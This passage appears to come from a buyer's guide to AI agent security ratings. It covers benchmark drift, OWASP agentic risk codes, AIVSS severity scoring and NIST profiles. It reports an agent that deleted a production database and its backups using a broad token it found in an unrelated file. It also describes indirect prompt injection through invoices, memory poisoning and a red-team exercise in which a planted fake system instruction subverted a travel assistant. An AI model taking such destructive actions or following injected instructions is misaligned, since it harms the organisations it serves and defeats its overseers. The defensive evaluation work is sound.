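References that score near 100 are of little use. Haiku lost only 1.68 points in May, so a random change of half a point would have changed its ratio by about 30%. A good reference set includes both weak and strong systems, which the tester runs on its own machines with the same settings every time. A model behind a provider's online service is a poor reference because the provider can change it.

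Reference systems also can't show that an attack set is out of date. If the attacks never change, the reference systems will score the same for years while real attackers switch to new methods. In July 2025, CalypsoAI noticed that a well-publicised attack called Crescendo was working less and less often, while two of its own attacks still worked well. The company suspected that developers were patching the attacks they had read about. An agent's score on old attacks can therefore rise without the agent becoming much harder to attack.

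If only the formula changes and the publisher releases the component scores, a buyer can recalculate an old rating exactly under the new formula. The Cloud Security Alliance announced new weights for its RiskRubric ratings, which cut security from 25% to 20% and added a category called excessive agency at 16%. Under these weights, the overall score of an unchanged product that scores 40 on excessive agency and 80 on everything else would fall from 80 to 73.6.

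For a single product, the surest way to compare versions is to run the old version on the new attacks. Suppose the invoice agent had a breach rate of 4% in May, and the updated agent has a rate of 6% on a new attack set in August. If the May version has a rate of 9% on the August attacks, the new attacks are harder and the update has helped. The vendor has to keep the old version available for this test, which a buyer can ask for in advance.

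### When only one model moves

If one model's score changes sharply while the others barely move, the model or its setup has probably changed. Grok 4's CASI score rose from 3.32 in August 2025, the lowest on record at the time, to 76.06 that October. Over the same two months, the scores of Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4 each changed by less than two points. When Grok 4.20 later scored far above an earlier Grok model, F5 Labs said it couldn't tell whether the change was permanent or came from a rewritten system prompt that xAI might change again.

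A model can also change publicly while keeping the same name. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later, after a US government order prompted by a jailbreak. It returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to F5 Labs, sends some coding requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. This revised version scored 98.01 in August, so the score can't support a company's decision to approve Fable 5 in its first three days. Anyone using the score now should know that Opus 4.8 may answer some of the requests.

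A newer version of a model can score higher or lower than the one before it. In December 2025, GPT-5.1 scored almost four points below GPT-5. A month later, GPT-5.2 scored 11 points above GPT-5.1. The two scores in each comparison come from the same month's table, so a change in the test can't explain either difference.

Comparisons across months are less reliable. In early December 2026, F5 Labs listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.34, below Fable 5's August score of 98.01. Claude Opus 5 scored 94.65, almost the same as in August, which suggests that the test hadn't become much harder. But GPT-5.6 Terra had gained three points, and two hosted models are a small sample for judging whether the test changed. A buyer can at least conclude that Fable 5's score doesn't apply to Fable 5.2.

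### Old results under new dates

A score may be older than the table that lists it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ARS of 94.57 in all eight monthly tables from November 2025 to June 2026, and Phi-4 had 87.34 in 12 consecutive tables. F5 measures ARS with AI attackers that adapt during the test, so repeated tests would rarely agree to two decimal places. F5 most likely ran each test once and carried the result forward.

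All ten ARS figures in the February table match January's exactly, even though F5 Labs' *AI capabilities are advancing faster than AI security* (2026) announced that a new attack now contributed to both CASI and ARS. F5's *Securing Agentic AI* says that the two scores detect behavioural drift by tracking changes over time, but a score carried over from an earlier test can't detect drift.

An old result may still be accurate if the model hasn't changed, but comparing it with newer results is unreliable. In June, Haiku scored 94.57, just above Claude Opus 4.8, which was new to the table at 93.50. If F5 had tested Haiku in November, the two models may have faced different attacks. The figures changed in July and August, with Haiku falling to 90.61 in August, so F5 seems to have rerun the tests by then.

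The archived CASI table for February 2026 is wrong and can't be relied on. It repeats April's table line by line, including GPT-5.4, which doesn't appear in March. The error also hides a large drop and recovery in the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini. F5 praised both models in its April note for gaining about 30 points since February, when they had scored in the low to mid 50s. But they had scored 81.98 and 85.80 in January, so most of the gain was a recovery.

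Older models also disappear from the public tables while customers still use them. F5's May note gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 98.43 for April, higher than any model in that month's top ten, but the table leaves it out. A buyer who runs an older version may have to ask F5 for its score and the test date.

### As shipped and as configured

Even a recent score for the right version may come from a different configuration. One setting can matter more than the choice of model. In June 2026, Grok 4.20 scored 9.18 with reasoning, the step-by-step working a model does before it answers, and 51.95 without it. F5 concluded that models that reason more are easier to persuade. In October 2025 it had concluded the opposite, because Grok 4 Fast scored 80.69 with reasoning and 70.65 without. Buyers can't reliably predict the effect of changing this setting, so they should test it.

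Configuration matters for whole agents too, so AIRQ's publishers advise scoring them both as shipped and as configured. Adversa AI's *The AI risk quadrant for agents* says the two scores are routinely points apart. According to Help Net Security, the difference can exceed that between entire classes of agent, so the purchasing department may approve one configuration while the security team ends up with another.

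The published AIRQ ratings cover only the product as shipped. Adversa AI's *Attack Surface × Blast Radius × Defense Controls* says they exclude the extra protection in enterprise editions or self-hosted installations. A company that pays for such an edition may be safer than the rating suggests, or less safe if its staff have connected the agent to more systems or switched off an approval step.

### The data and permissions around the agent

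An agent with broad permissions can be a serious risk even if its model scores well. In late April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Opus 4.6 had a CASI of 96.71 in that month's table, but there was no attacker, so CASI couldn't have predicted the incident. According to F5 Labs, the agent ran into a login problem during a routine task and found an access token in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it allowed any operation, including deletion. A narrower token would have prevented the deletion without changing the model's score.

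When the personnel department adopts the invoice agent, only part of the earlier evidence carries over. Suppose 10% of attacks influence the agent in both departments. In accounts, where the agent can email only known suppliers, 30% of the attacks that influence it end in a breach. In personnel, where it can email anyone, 80% do. The overall breach rate is therefore 3% in accounts and 8% in personnel, even though the model, attacks and guardrail are the same. Using 10% for both departments is also an assumption, since the places where an attacker can hide an attack differ between job applications and invoices.

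Reusing a score is usually safer when a change only removes tools or data access. If the company removes the agent's access to the contracts folder, the old breach rate will probably be higher than the new one, so the company can keep using it as a cautious estimate. The old rate may be too low if the company adds a tool or a data source.

### Expiry dates and retests

F5 describes its scores as comparative measures, "not permanent safety certifications", and advises reading them alongside the exact model version, the assessment date, the intended use and the surrounding controls. A company that records those details with each score can tell later whether the score still applies.

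AIRQ's publishers recommend a new audit every quarter. They argue in part that some kinds of agent have few known vulnerabilities only because researchers haven't yet looked for them. The agent security standard AIUC-1 also calls for quarterly tests. But a quarterly schedule alone is too slow. Fable 5 went from release to withdrawal to a revised version in just over three weeks. A quarterly deadline works best as a maximum age for a score when nothing has triggered an earlier retest.

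Providers can change a model without announcing it, so a buyer can also rerun a small, fixed set of attacks every month. If the results shift by more than chance would explain, something in the system has changed. Steady results are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the provider may have trained the model on those attacks.

Any of these changes should trigger a retest:

| Change | Example | What to run again |
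|---|---|---|
| Model | A new version, a revised model under the old name, or a different reasoning setting | The full attack test and the benign tasks |
| System prompt | New instructions about which emails to trust | The full attack test and the benign tasks |
| Tools | A connector to the calendar or a code shell | Attacks that arrive or act through the new tool, and a sample of the old ones |
| Permissions and data | Access to personnel files, or the removal of an approval step | Every attack that influenced the agent before, and new attacks aimed at the added data |
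| Guardrail version or settings | A higher threshold, or a switch from blocking to logging | The full attack test and the benign tasks, with the guardrail as installed |
| Attack set | A new monthly pack, or new scoring weights | The approved version and the reference systems, on the new set |

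## Mapping results to OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and severity scores

Vendors often try to make their results comparable by sorting them into a public framework. OWASP, a security non-profit, publishes lists of risks, and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' methods. Severity scores, such as OWASP's AIVSS, rate how serious a single flaw is. One vendor might report that an agent passed every test for "ASI01", and another that a product "covers the OWASP Top 10". These frameworks give testers common names and a common scale, but vendors still choose their own attacks and decide what counts as a pass.

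### Lists of risks and a catalogue of methods

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications covers any software built on a language model. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply chain risks, poisoning of data and models, unbounded consumption of computing resources, and misinformation. The last three are exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many systems store documents for searching), and improper handling of the model's output.

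The order of the OWASP list doesn't show how often each problem occurs. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the ranking is still based mainly on a community vote, although OWASP also analysed 7,714 incidents for this edition and found that the vote and the data differed in places. A product that handles the top risk well has therefore dealt with the problem experts worry about most, which may not be the most frequent one.

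The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) released in December 2025 as part of a "shared language" for the field, fits the products in this comparison better. Its ten categories have codes that vendors often quote:

| Code | Risk | What it could mean for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | A hidden instruction in an invoice sends the agent looking for contracts |
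| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses its email tool to send the contracts to a stranger |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent opens payroll files with a manager's login |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An update to an invoice-reading plug-in contains malicious code |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a script hidden in a spreadsheet |
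| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | A false bank account number stays in the agent's memory and diverts later payments |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker poses as the purchasing department's agent and approves an invoice |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One wrong total spreads to the agents that handle ordering and tax |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | The agent's urgent message persuades a clerk to approve a false payment |
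| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The agent starts paying bills that nobody asked it to handle |

ATLAS describes attacks from the attacker's side. It collects tactics, techniques and case studies from real attacks on AI systems. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as getting in or taking data out, and a technique is a way of doing it. MITRE has added techniques for attacking agents since October 2025, so a vendor that mapped its tests to ATLAS before then may have left out the ones most relevant to agents.

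### One attack under three sets of labels

The attack on the contracts folder shows how the frameworks fit together. The ATLAS column describes the steps in plain words, and a tester would replace them with the current technique codes:

| Step | OWASP list for LLM applications | OWASP list for agents | Step as ATLAS would treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invoice arrives with a hidden instruction, and the agent follows it | Prompt injection | ASI01 | Getting in through indirect prompt injection |
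| The agent finds and opens the contracts folder | Excessive agency | ASI02 | Collecting data |
| The agent emails the folder to a stranger | Sensitive information disclosure | ASI02 | Taking data out through the agent's own tool |

The labels help a buyer find similar tests in two vendors' reports, but they don't show how the attack ended. Even if a guardrail stopped the email, the tester would use the same codes for the attempt, so the buyer also needs the record of events described earlier.

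Another competent tester might choose different codes. For example, if the agent reached the folder through an employee's login, ASI03 would fit the second step at least as well as ASI02. A code's meaning can also change between editions. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that the 2026 edition of the LLM list kept all ten categories but reordered eight and renamed one. Number 3 was supply chain risk in the 2025 edition and is excessive agency in the 2026 edition, so a report that cites only the number is ambiguous.

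OWASP (2026) has expanded the new edition's mappings to ATLAS, NIST's documents and the agentic list, which saves testers some work. But converting results between frameworks can lose information. OWASP's severity score document uses a separate set of ten agent risks and matches each ASI category to a primary risk in that set. ASI02 and ASI05 are both matched to tool misuse, and ASI03 and ASI10 to access control violations. No ASI category has untraceability or unsafe interaction with critical systems as its primary match. A vendor that tested all ten ASI categories and converted its results by primary match would appear to have skipped those two risks.

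### Two truthful claims of coverage

Suppose two vendors each advertise "coverage of the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications". Their test records look like this:

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01, agent goal hijack | 5 requests typed into the chat; the agent refused 5 | 200 invoices with hidden instructions; no breach for 188 |
| ASI02, tool misuse | 5 typed requests; the agent refused 4 | 150 attacks through the email and file tools; no breach for 144 |
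| ASI06, memory poisoning | 5 typed requests; the agent refused 4 | 50 false records, checked in later sessions; no breach for 46 |
| Other seven categories | 5 typed requests each; the agent refused at least 4 | Engineers reviewed the design but ran no attacks |
| Tries per attack | 1 | 10 |
| Evidence | The agent's reply | Tool calls and outgoing mail |
| Pass mark | 80% | 95% |
| Result | Passed 10 of 10 categories | Passed 1 of the 3 categories it attacked |

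Both claims are true, because vendor A attacked every category and vendor B examined every category. Vendor A can also advertise a perfect record. But if vendor B used an 80% pass mark, it would pass all three categories it attacked, because 92% to 96% of the attacks ended without a breach.

Vendor A's results are weak evidence. By the calculation used earlier for tests with no breaches, even the five refusals out of five for ASI01 are consistent with an attack success rate of up to 45%. Vendor A also never tested an instruction hidden in an invoice, the attack the buyer is most worried about. The buyer knows much more about vendor B's agent, but these results don't show that it is safer.

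A useful coverage table has numbers instead of ticks. For each category, it should give the number of distinct attacks and breaches, the entry point, the tries allowed and what counts as a breach. It should also mark any category that the vendor only reviewed on paper.

Buyers should be just as careful when a vendor only presents its product alongside the list. Akamai, which sells network security, presents its AI firewall in an article about the 2026 LLM list. The firewall inspects prompts and responses, so it could help against prompt injection, but it is hard to see how it would detect tampering with a model's training data, another risk on the list.

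### Nine findings from a travel assistant

Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) gives a real example of results sorted by OWASP category. Milliman, a consulting firm, built a fictional travel assistant that helps people book holidays in Cornwall. The agent had instructions to stay on that subject and an input guardrail to enforce them. DeepKeep, a company that tests and protects AI systems, then attacked it through its public interface, without seeing the code. An automated attacker ran realistic attacks at scale, and researchers handled the more difficult conversations by hand. They reported nine findings:

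| Category | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| ASI01 and ASI09 | Confirmed a free hotel night after the attacker planted a fake system instruction and pleaded hardship |
| ASI02 | Called a tool so many times that it hit an outside service's limit |
| ASI02 | Inserted fake records in the hotel database and added a column |
| ASI02 | Added a database column after a gradual series of requests |
| ASI02 | Gave the weather outside its permitted regions |
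| ASI05 | Wrote Python and JavaScript code on request |
| ASI06 | Disclosed a supposed third party's booking details |
| ASI09 | Revealed a database query and internal system calls |
| ASI10 | Invented a "horror story" about conflict between tourists and locals |

Milliman writes in its summary that attackers could bypass the guardrail across "virtually the entire OWASP taxonomy". The findings fall in six of the ten categories, so Milliman's later phrase, "more than half", is more accurate. Nothing appears under ASI03, ASI04, ASI07 or ASI08, but that doesn't mean the agent passed in those categories. DeepKeep may have tried those attacks and failed, or it may not have tried them. Some would have been difficult from outside, since a tester who sees only the public interface can hardly tamper with the agent's software suppliers.

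The number of findings in a category is also a poor measure of the agent's weakness in that category. Two of the four ASI02 findings involve adding a column to the database, and another tester might have counted them as one. The four also differ greatly in importance. Answering a question about the weather elsewhere is harmless, while altering a booking database could ruin somebody's holiday. Some labels are debatable too. ASI10 is meant for agents that drift or act well outside their scope, but an invented story about tourists looks more like an ordinary factual error.

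Milliman also tested DeepKeep's firewall on the agent. It blocked 94% of attacks and 4% of legitimate requests, which met the agreed targets. But Milliman doesn't say how many attacks it used or how the firewall did in each category, so these results can't be added to the table above. A buyer should also ask whether DeepKeep had already seen the test attacks when it developed the firewall.

The firewall inspected only the user's messages. In a separate example, Milliman describes a hotel owner who adds a fake safety notice to the hotel's database record, claiming that the authorities have suspended every rival's licence. When a user later asks an innocent question about rooms in Newquay, the agent recommends only that hotel. The user's message contains nothing for such a firewall to block. Milliman concludes that guardrails are needed at several points, but a reader who saw only a single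 94% score for the whole product would not know why.

### What happened with ATT&CK

Security buyers have already seen similar mappings to ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Endpoint detection products, which watch laptops and servers for signs of an intruder, rely largely on detection rules. Vendors tag each rule with an ATT&CK technique, and many advertise the share of techniques their products cover.

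*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examined the rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. The products covered between 48% and 55% of the 191 ATT&CK techniques. But the vendors considered many of their own rules low or medium risk, and analysts are less likely to act on those. With only the higher-risk rules counted, Splunk's coverage fell from 52% to 25% and Elastic's from 48% to 26%.

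Complete coverage wouldn't have been a sensible goal either, because adding rules for some techniques would raise a vendor's coverage figure but make its product worse. None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques. For 21 of those, the researchers judged the available detection methods ineffective, often because they would cause too many false alarms. Another 13 involved systems that endpoint products don't monitor.

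The products also labeled the same threats inconsistently. The researchers found 37 threats, such as particular viruses and criminal groups, that at least two products had rules for. For 19 of them, no two products shared a technique label, and the labels matched completely for only one threat.

In one case, Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for detecting suspicious use of nslookup, a Windows tool for looking up internet addresses. Elastic labelled the behaviour as an attacker controlling the machine, while Splunk labelled it as an attacker stealing data. Both labels are reasonable, but a buyer comparing coverage tables would think each product detected something the other missed.

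A cyber-risk company told the researchers that its customers often chose products by their advertised coverage and took 90% coverage to mean 90% secure. That reading is wrong even when two vendors agree on a label, because attackers can carry out one technique in many ways and a single rule may detect only one of them. Similarly, a vendor that tests one hidden instruction and marks ASI01 as covered may miss other attacks in that category.

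### Gaps that shared names reveal

A MITRE staff member told Virkud and colleagues that the inconsistent labels might even be a good thing, because buyers should look in detail at what a product detects instead of counting techniques. The researchers agreed that experienced analysts can cope with differing labels when they use ATT&CK to explain an attack, but they objected to using it as a measure of security.

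Shared category names help buyers find what is missing. Because all three products used ATT&CK, the researchers could see that the products together covered only four of the ten techniques for reconnaissance, the stage at which an attacker gathers information about a target. Elastic covered none. Similarly, because Milliman used the OWASP codes, a buyer can see that four of them have no findings and ask why.

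MITRE also runs public evaluations in which security products face simulated attacks. It maintains that these have no winners, but Virkud and colleagues found 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in their marketing, 12 of them to promote their performance in the evaluations. Some vendors also pass on MITRE's advice. For example, Palo Alto Networks' *The Essential Guide to the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* offers considerations to help buyers judge for themselves which product suits them.

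The policy may frustrate buyers who want a simple ranking, but it fits what the evaluations can show, because the best product depends on which attacks a company faces and how many false alarms its staff can handle. Detailed results also let outsiders do their own analysis. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) is one example. Publishers of agent security scores could also release results for each attack under OWASP or ATLAS labels, without an overall coverage percentage.

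### How AIVSS scores a flaw

A severity score is meant to distinguish Milliman's harmless weather report from its altered database, which neither OWASP's lists nor ATLAS would do. The established score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a software flaw from 0 to 10 by how an attacker could exploit it and how much damage could follow.

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with the CVSS score and adds to it if the agent's abilities could make the flaw worse. According to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, and it appears to be the latest. The formula is:

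AIVSS = [*C* + (10 − *C*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*] × *M*

- *C* is the flaw's score under CVSS version 4.0.
- *F* is the sum of ten factors describing the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1.
- *T* is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown that an attack works, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical.
- *M* is 1.00 if the agent has weak defences or none, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong.

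The part in square brackets takes the CVSS score and adds part of the difference between that score and 10. It adds a larger part for agents with more autonomy, stronger tools or longer memory. A score of 9.0 or more is Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, and any lower score above zero is Low.

In one OWASP example, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant so that it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but the agent's factors add up to 6.5, which raises the AIVSS score to 7.1. AIVSS is more useful here than CVSS, which would put the problem near the bottom of the list. OWASP advises limiting what the agent can do in such cases, since fixing the underlying flaw would barely lower the risk.

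### Two assessors, one flaw

Now suppose two assessors score the flaw that lets a malicious invoice take the contracts folder. They agree on a CVSS score of 6.0, and since a tester has already made the attack work, they both set *T* at 0.97. They differ on some of the factors:

| Factor | What it measures | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Autonomy | Acting without human approval | 1.0 | 0.5 |
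| Tools | Range and power of the agent's tools | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Language | Control through ordinary language | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Context | Use of surrounding information to decide | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Different actions for the same input | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Difficulty of tracing decisions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Memory of earlier work | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identity | Switching between roles or accounts | 0.0 | 0.0 |
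| Multi-agent | Dependence on other agents | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Self-modification | Changing its own instructions or code | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sum (*F*) | | 6.0 | 4.0 |

Both sets of judgments are defensible. The first assessor gives tools a 1.0 because the agent can read every shared folder, while the second gives them a 0.5 because the agent can write only to the ledger and the mailbox.

They also disagree about the defences, and the OWASP document supports both choices. The agent has a guardrail that nobody has tested against realistic attacks. The first assessor sets *M* at 1.00, because OWASP tells assessors to assume weak defences unless they can demonstrate effective ones. The second sets it at 0.83, because OWASP's definition of partial defences includes unvalidated ones.

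The first assessor's score is 6.0 + 4.0 × 0.6 × 0.97, or 8.3, which is High. The second assessor's score is (6.0 + 4.0 × 0.4 × 0.97) × 0.83, or 6.3, which is Medium. If both had set *M* at 1.00, the second score would have been 7.6 and both would have been High. The disagreement about the guardrail therefore changed the score more than the four disagreements about the agent's factors combined.

*M* multiplies the whole score, so with strong defences even a flaw with a CVSS score of 10 can't score above 6.7, which is Medium. With partial defences the maximum is 8.3, so nothing can be Critical. A vendor that rates its own defences as strong can therefore remove every High and Critical rating from its report. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier for strong defences as provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work. Until then, a buyer should also ask for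 the score with *M* set to 1.00.

Without credit for defences, AIVSS scores cluster near the top of the scale. OWASP scores ten examples, one for each of its agent risks. Their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four severity bands, but their AIVSS scores put seven in Critical and three in High. OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equal, so an organisation following that advice would have seven top priorities out of ten.

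The version matters as well. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, scored 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments. They used version 0.5 of AIVSS, which averages the CVSS score and the factor sum instead of adding to the CVSS score. Putting two of their threats into the newer formula gives very different results:

| Threat | CVSS | Factor sum | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
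|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Poisoned information before the user signs | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 (High) | 9.4 (Critical) |
| A single agent reuses a payment authorisation | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 (Medium) | 9.3 (Critical) |

The comparison assumes that the factor sums stay the same, although version 0.8 replaced the planning factor with one for control through language. Changing that factor by half a point would change either score by at most about 0.1. If a vendor quotes an AIVSS score without the version, the score could be off by two severity bands.

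### How consistently people assign the scores

The two assessors above agreed on the CVSS score, but real assessors often disagree. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to rate four flaws each. The hardest question was whether a flaw could affect systems beyond the one that contained it. For every flaw where the researchers examined this, about 60% of participants gave one answer and 40% gave the other.

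Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed their severity ratings. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. Consulting the official documentation helped, but about 30% of participants had never read it.

The study used CVSS 3.1. Version 4.0, which AIVSS requires, replaced the most confusing question with separate ratings for the affected system and for systems beyond it. That may have helped, but other questions are still difficult, such as whether an attack requires someone other than the attacker to take part. In its example of the manipulated assistant, OWASP says it does, because the attacker has to talk to the agent. Under the CVSS definition, the attacker's own part shouldn't count, so if nobody else has to take part, the CVSS score should be higher than 2.1.

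Organisations that score flaws professionally also disagree. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared the ratings of 266 organisations with those in the US government's vulnerability database. For 73% of the organisations, the typical rating differed from the government's on at least one of the eight CVSS questions. In one example, Microsoft described several flaws in identical words, but their ratings were as far apart as Medium and Critical. Some of the differences are justified, since a short description can leave out details that affect the rating. The researchers also found that consistency has improved since 2025.

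Researchers have begun to test AIVSS in the same way. Aviv and colleagues used eight raters to check whether independent experts would assign the same severity bands as the study. Some of the agreement in such a test may be due to chance, because experts will often choose the same band when most threats belong in only one or two, and only eight of the study's 48 threats reached High in any setting.

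Most respondents to Wunder and colleagues' survey thought CVSS was inconsistent, and most still found it useful. It is reasonable to see AIVSS the same way. A severity band can help a security team decide what to look at first, and the list of factors makes an assessor's reasoning easy to check. A difference of a point or two between two vendors' scores is much weaker evidence, especially if each vendor scored its own product.

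### Severity and frequency

Even a consistent severity score wouldn't show how often breaches happen. The AIVSS formula doesn't include an attack success rate. If an update to the invoice agent cuts its breach rate from 4% to 1%, the AIVSS score stays the same unless the assessor moves the defences into a better category.

Research on ordinary software shows that a flaw's severity and its likelihood of being exploited can differ widely. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS, which rates severity, with EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. Once sorted into bands, the two sets of scores agreed no more often than they would by chance. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four scoring systems in which only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four. These disagreements don't necessarily mean the scores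 are wrong, because attackers may exploit a minor flaw more often than a severe one.

Suppose the invoice agent has two flaws. One exposes the contracts folder and has an AIVSS score of 8.3. Attackers try it ten times a year and succeed 5% of the time, which causes one breach every two years on average. The other lets attackers send advertising to the company's suppliers and scores 5.0. Attackers try it 2,000 times a year with the same success rate, which causes 100 breaches a year. Ranking the flaws by severity is correct if the company wants to avoid its worst loss, but it doesn't predict the number of incidents, because the lower-scoring flaw causes 200 times as many.

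The scores can't be averaged either. OWASP warns that the step from 5 to 6 isn't the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10, so a vendor's "average AIVSS of 5.2" has no clear meaning. For the same reason, multiplying a severity score by a breach rate doesn't give an expected loss.

A buyer can ask for both kinds of information about each test case. An entry for the contracts attack might read "ASI01 and ASI02; indirect injection through an invoice; 5 breaches in 100 attacks, one try each; AIVSS 0.8 score of 8.3, with no credit for defences". If the vendor attaches the ten factor values and the CVSS ratings, the buyer's staff can rescore the flaw for the way they plan to use the agent.

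## Using NIST profiles to set common requirements

OWASP's categories and severity scores describe what can go wrong with an agent. A buyer writing requirements also needs to say what an agent and its maker should achieve, in terms that apply to every bidder. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes lists of such outcomes, called frameworks, and profiles that adapt them to a particular use. These help a buyer decide what to ask for, but the buyer must still set how good a bidder's answer has to be.

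### How a profile works

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, now in version 2.0, has six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each function is divided into categories, and each category into specific outcomes. PR.AA-05, for example, is the fifth outcome in the access control category of the protect function. To meet it, an organisation defines, enforces and reviews access permissions, and gives each user only the access their job requires, a principle known as least privilege. The framework doesn't prescribe a product or method for doing this.

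A community profile applies the framework to a concern that many organisations share. NIST has made them for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications, among others. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) proposes a priority from 1 (highest) to 3 for each outcome, with separate priorities for securing AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attackers who use AI. For securing AI systems, PR.AA-05 has priority 1, and ID.IM-02, which covers improvements identified through security tests such as AI red-teaming, has priority 3.

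Red-teaming may still be important despite its low priority. Many of the priority 3 outcomes come with the comment that standard cybersecurity practices apply, so the low priority may mean only that AI adds little to what a security team should already be doing.

An organisation can then draw up its own current profile, which records the outcomes it achieves now, and target profile, which records the outcomes it wants to achieve. It can use the gap between them as a work plan. For example, if the invoice agent can open every shared folder but the target allows access only to the invoice folder, the company knows which permissions to remove. This method compares an organisation with its own goals, so a small gap may only mean that the goals were modest.

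### Where the documents stand

Anyone looking for NIST's documents on AI now needs to search for both old and new names. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST has since renamed several programmes but has not changed the documents it had already issued.

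The broadest document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which covers risks to people and society as well as to computer systems. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Version 1.0 came out in January 2023, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* describes it as voluntary and under revision. The Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), released in July 2024, supplements it with guidance on risks specific to generative AI and suggests actions to manage them. This profile is older than almost every model in the tables above. As of April 2026, another profile, for critical infrastructure, was still only a concept note.

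The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) is still a preliminary draft. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. NIST had planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but its *Cyber SI Profile*, as the project is now called, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" in mid-November. The priorities above could therefore change.

The control overlays would be the most specific of these documents. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, such as access limits and penetration tests. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls tailored from that catalogue's baselines. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, including single agents and groups of agents. So far, NIST has released a concept paper and an outline of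 the overlay for predictive AI, but no overlay for agents. In the outline, from January 2026, NIST requests comments even on the proposed structure and level of detail, so an agent overlay may be a long way off.

### NIST's guidance on measurement

Frameworks, profiles and overlays describe what an organisation should do. NIST publishes its guidance on measuring AI systems in separate documents, many of them from CAISI, the centre whose hijacking tests were discussed earlier. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

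In January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of AI 800-2, with comments due by 31 March. The draft gives voluntary practices for choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI mentions procurement specialists among the users of such reports. A buyer could require every bidder to follow the same reporting practices, which would help fill in the missing details that make published scores hard to compare.

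AI 800-2 is less helpful for the attacks themselves. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that the draft focuses on capabilities and treats robustness as secondary, and asks NIST to add reliability. NAAIMES (2026), a guide to good evaluation practice from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-team testing and refers readers to AI 800-2, among other documents, for the additional problems of testing agents. CAISI expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation, which may include adversarial testing.

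NIST's AI 800-3 proposes analysing results with a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates how hard each question is as well as how well each AI model performs. On results from 22 language models and three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, this method often quantified uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. In a security test, attacks would take the place of questions. A tester who ran 42 attacks five times each could then estimate how much the result depended on those particular attacks. The published margins for FrontierBreach may not reflect that dependence.

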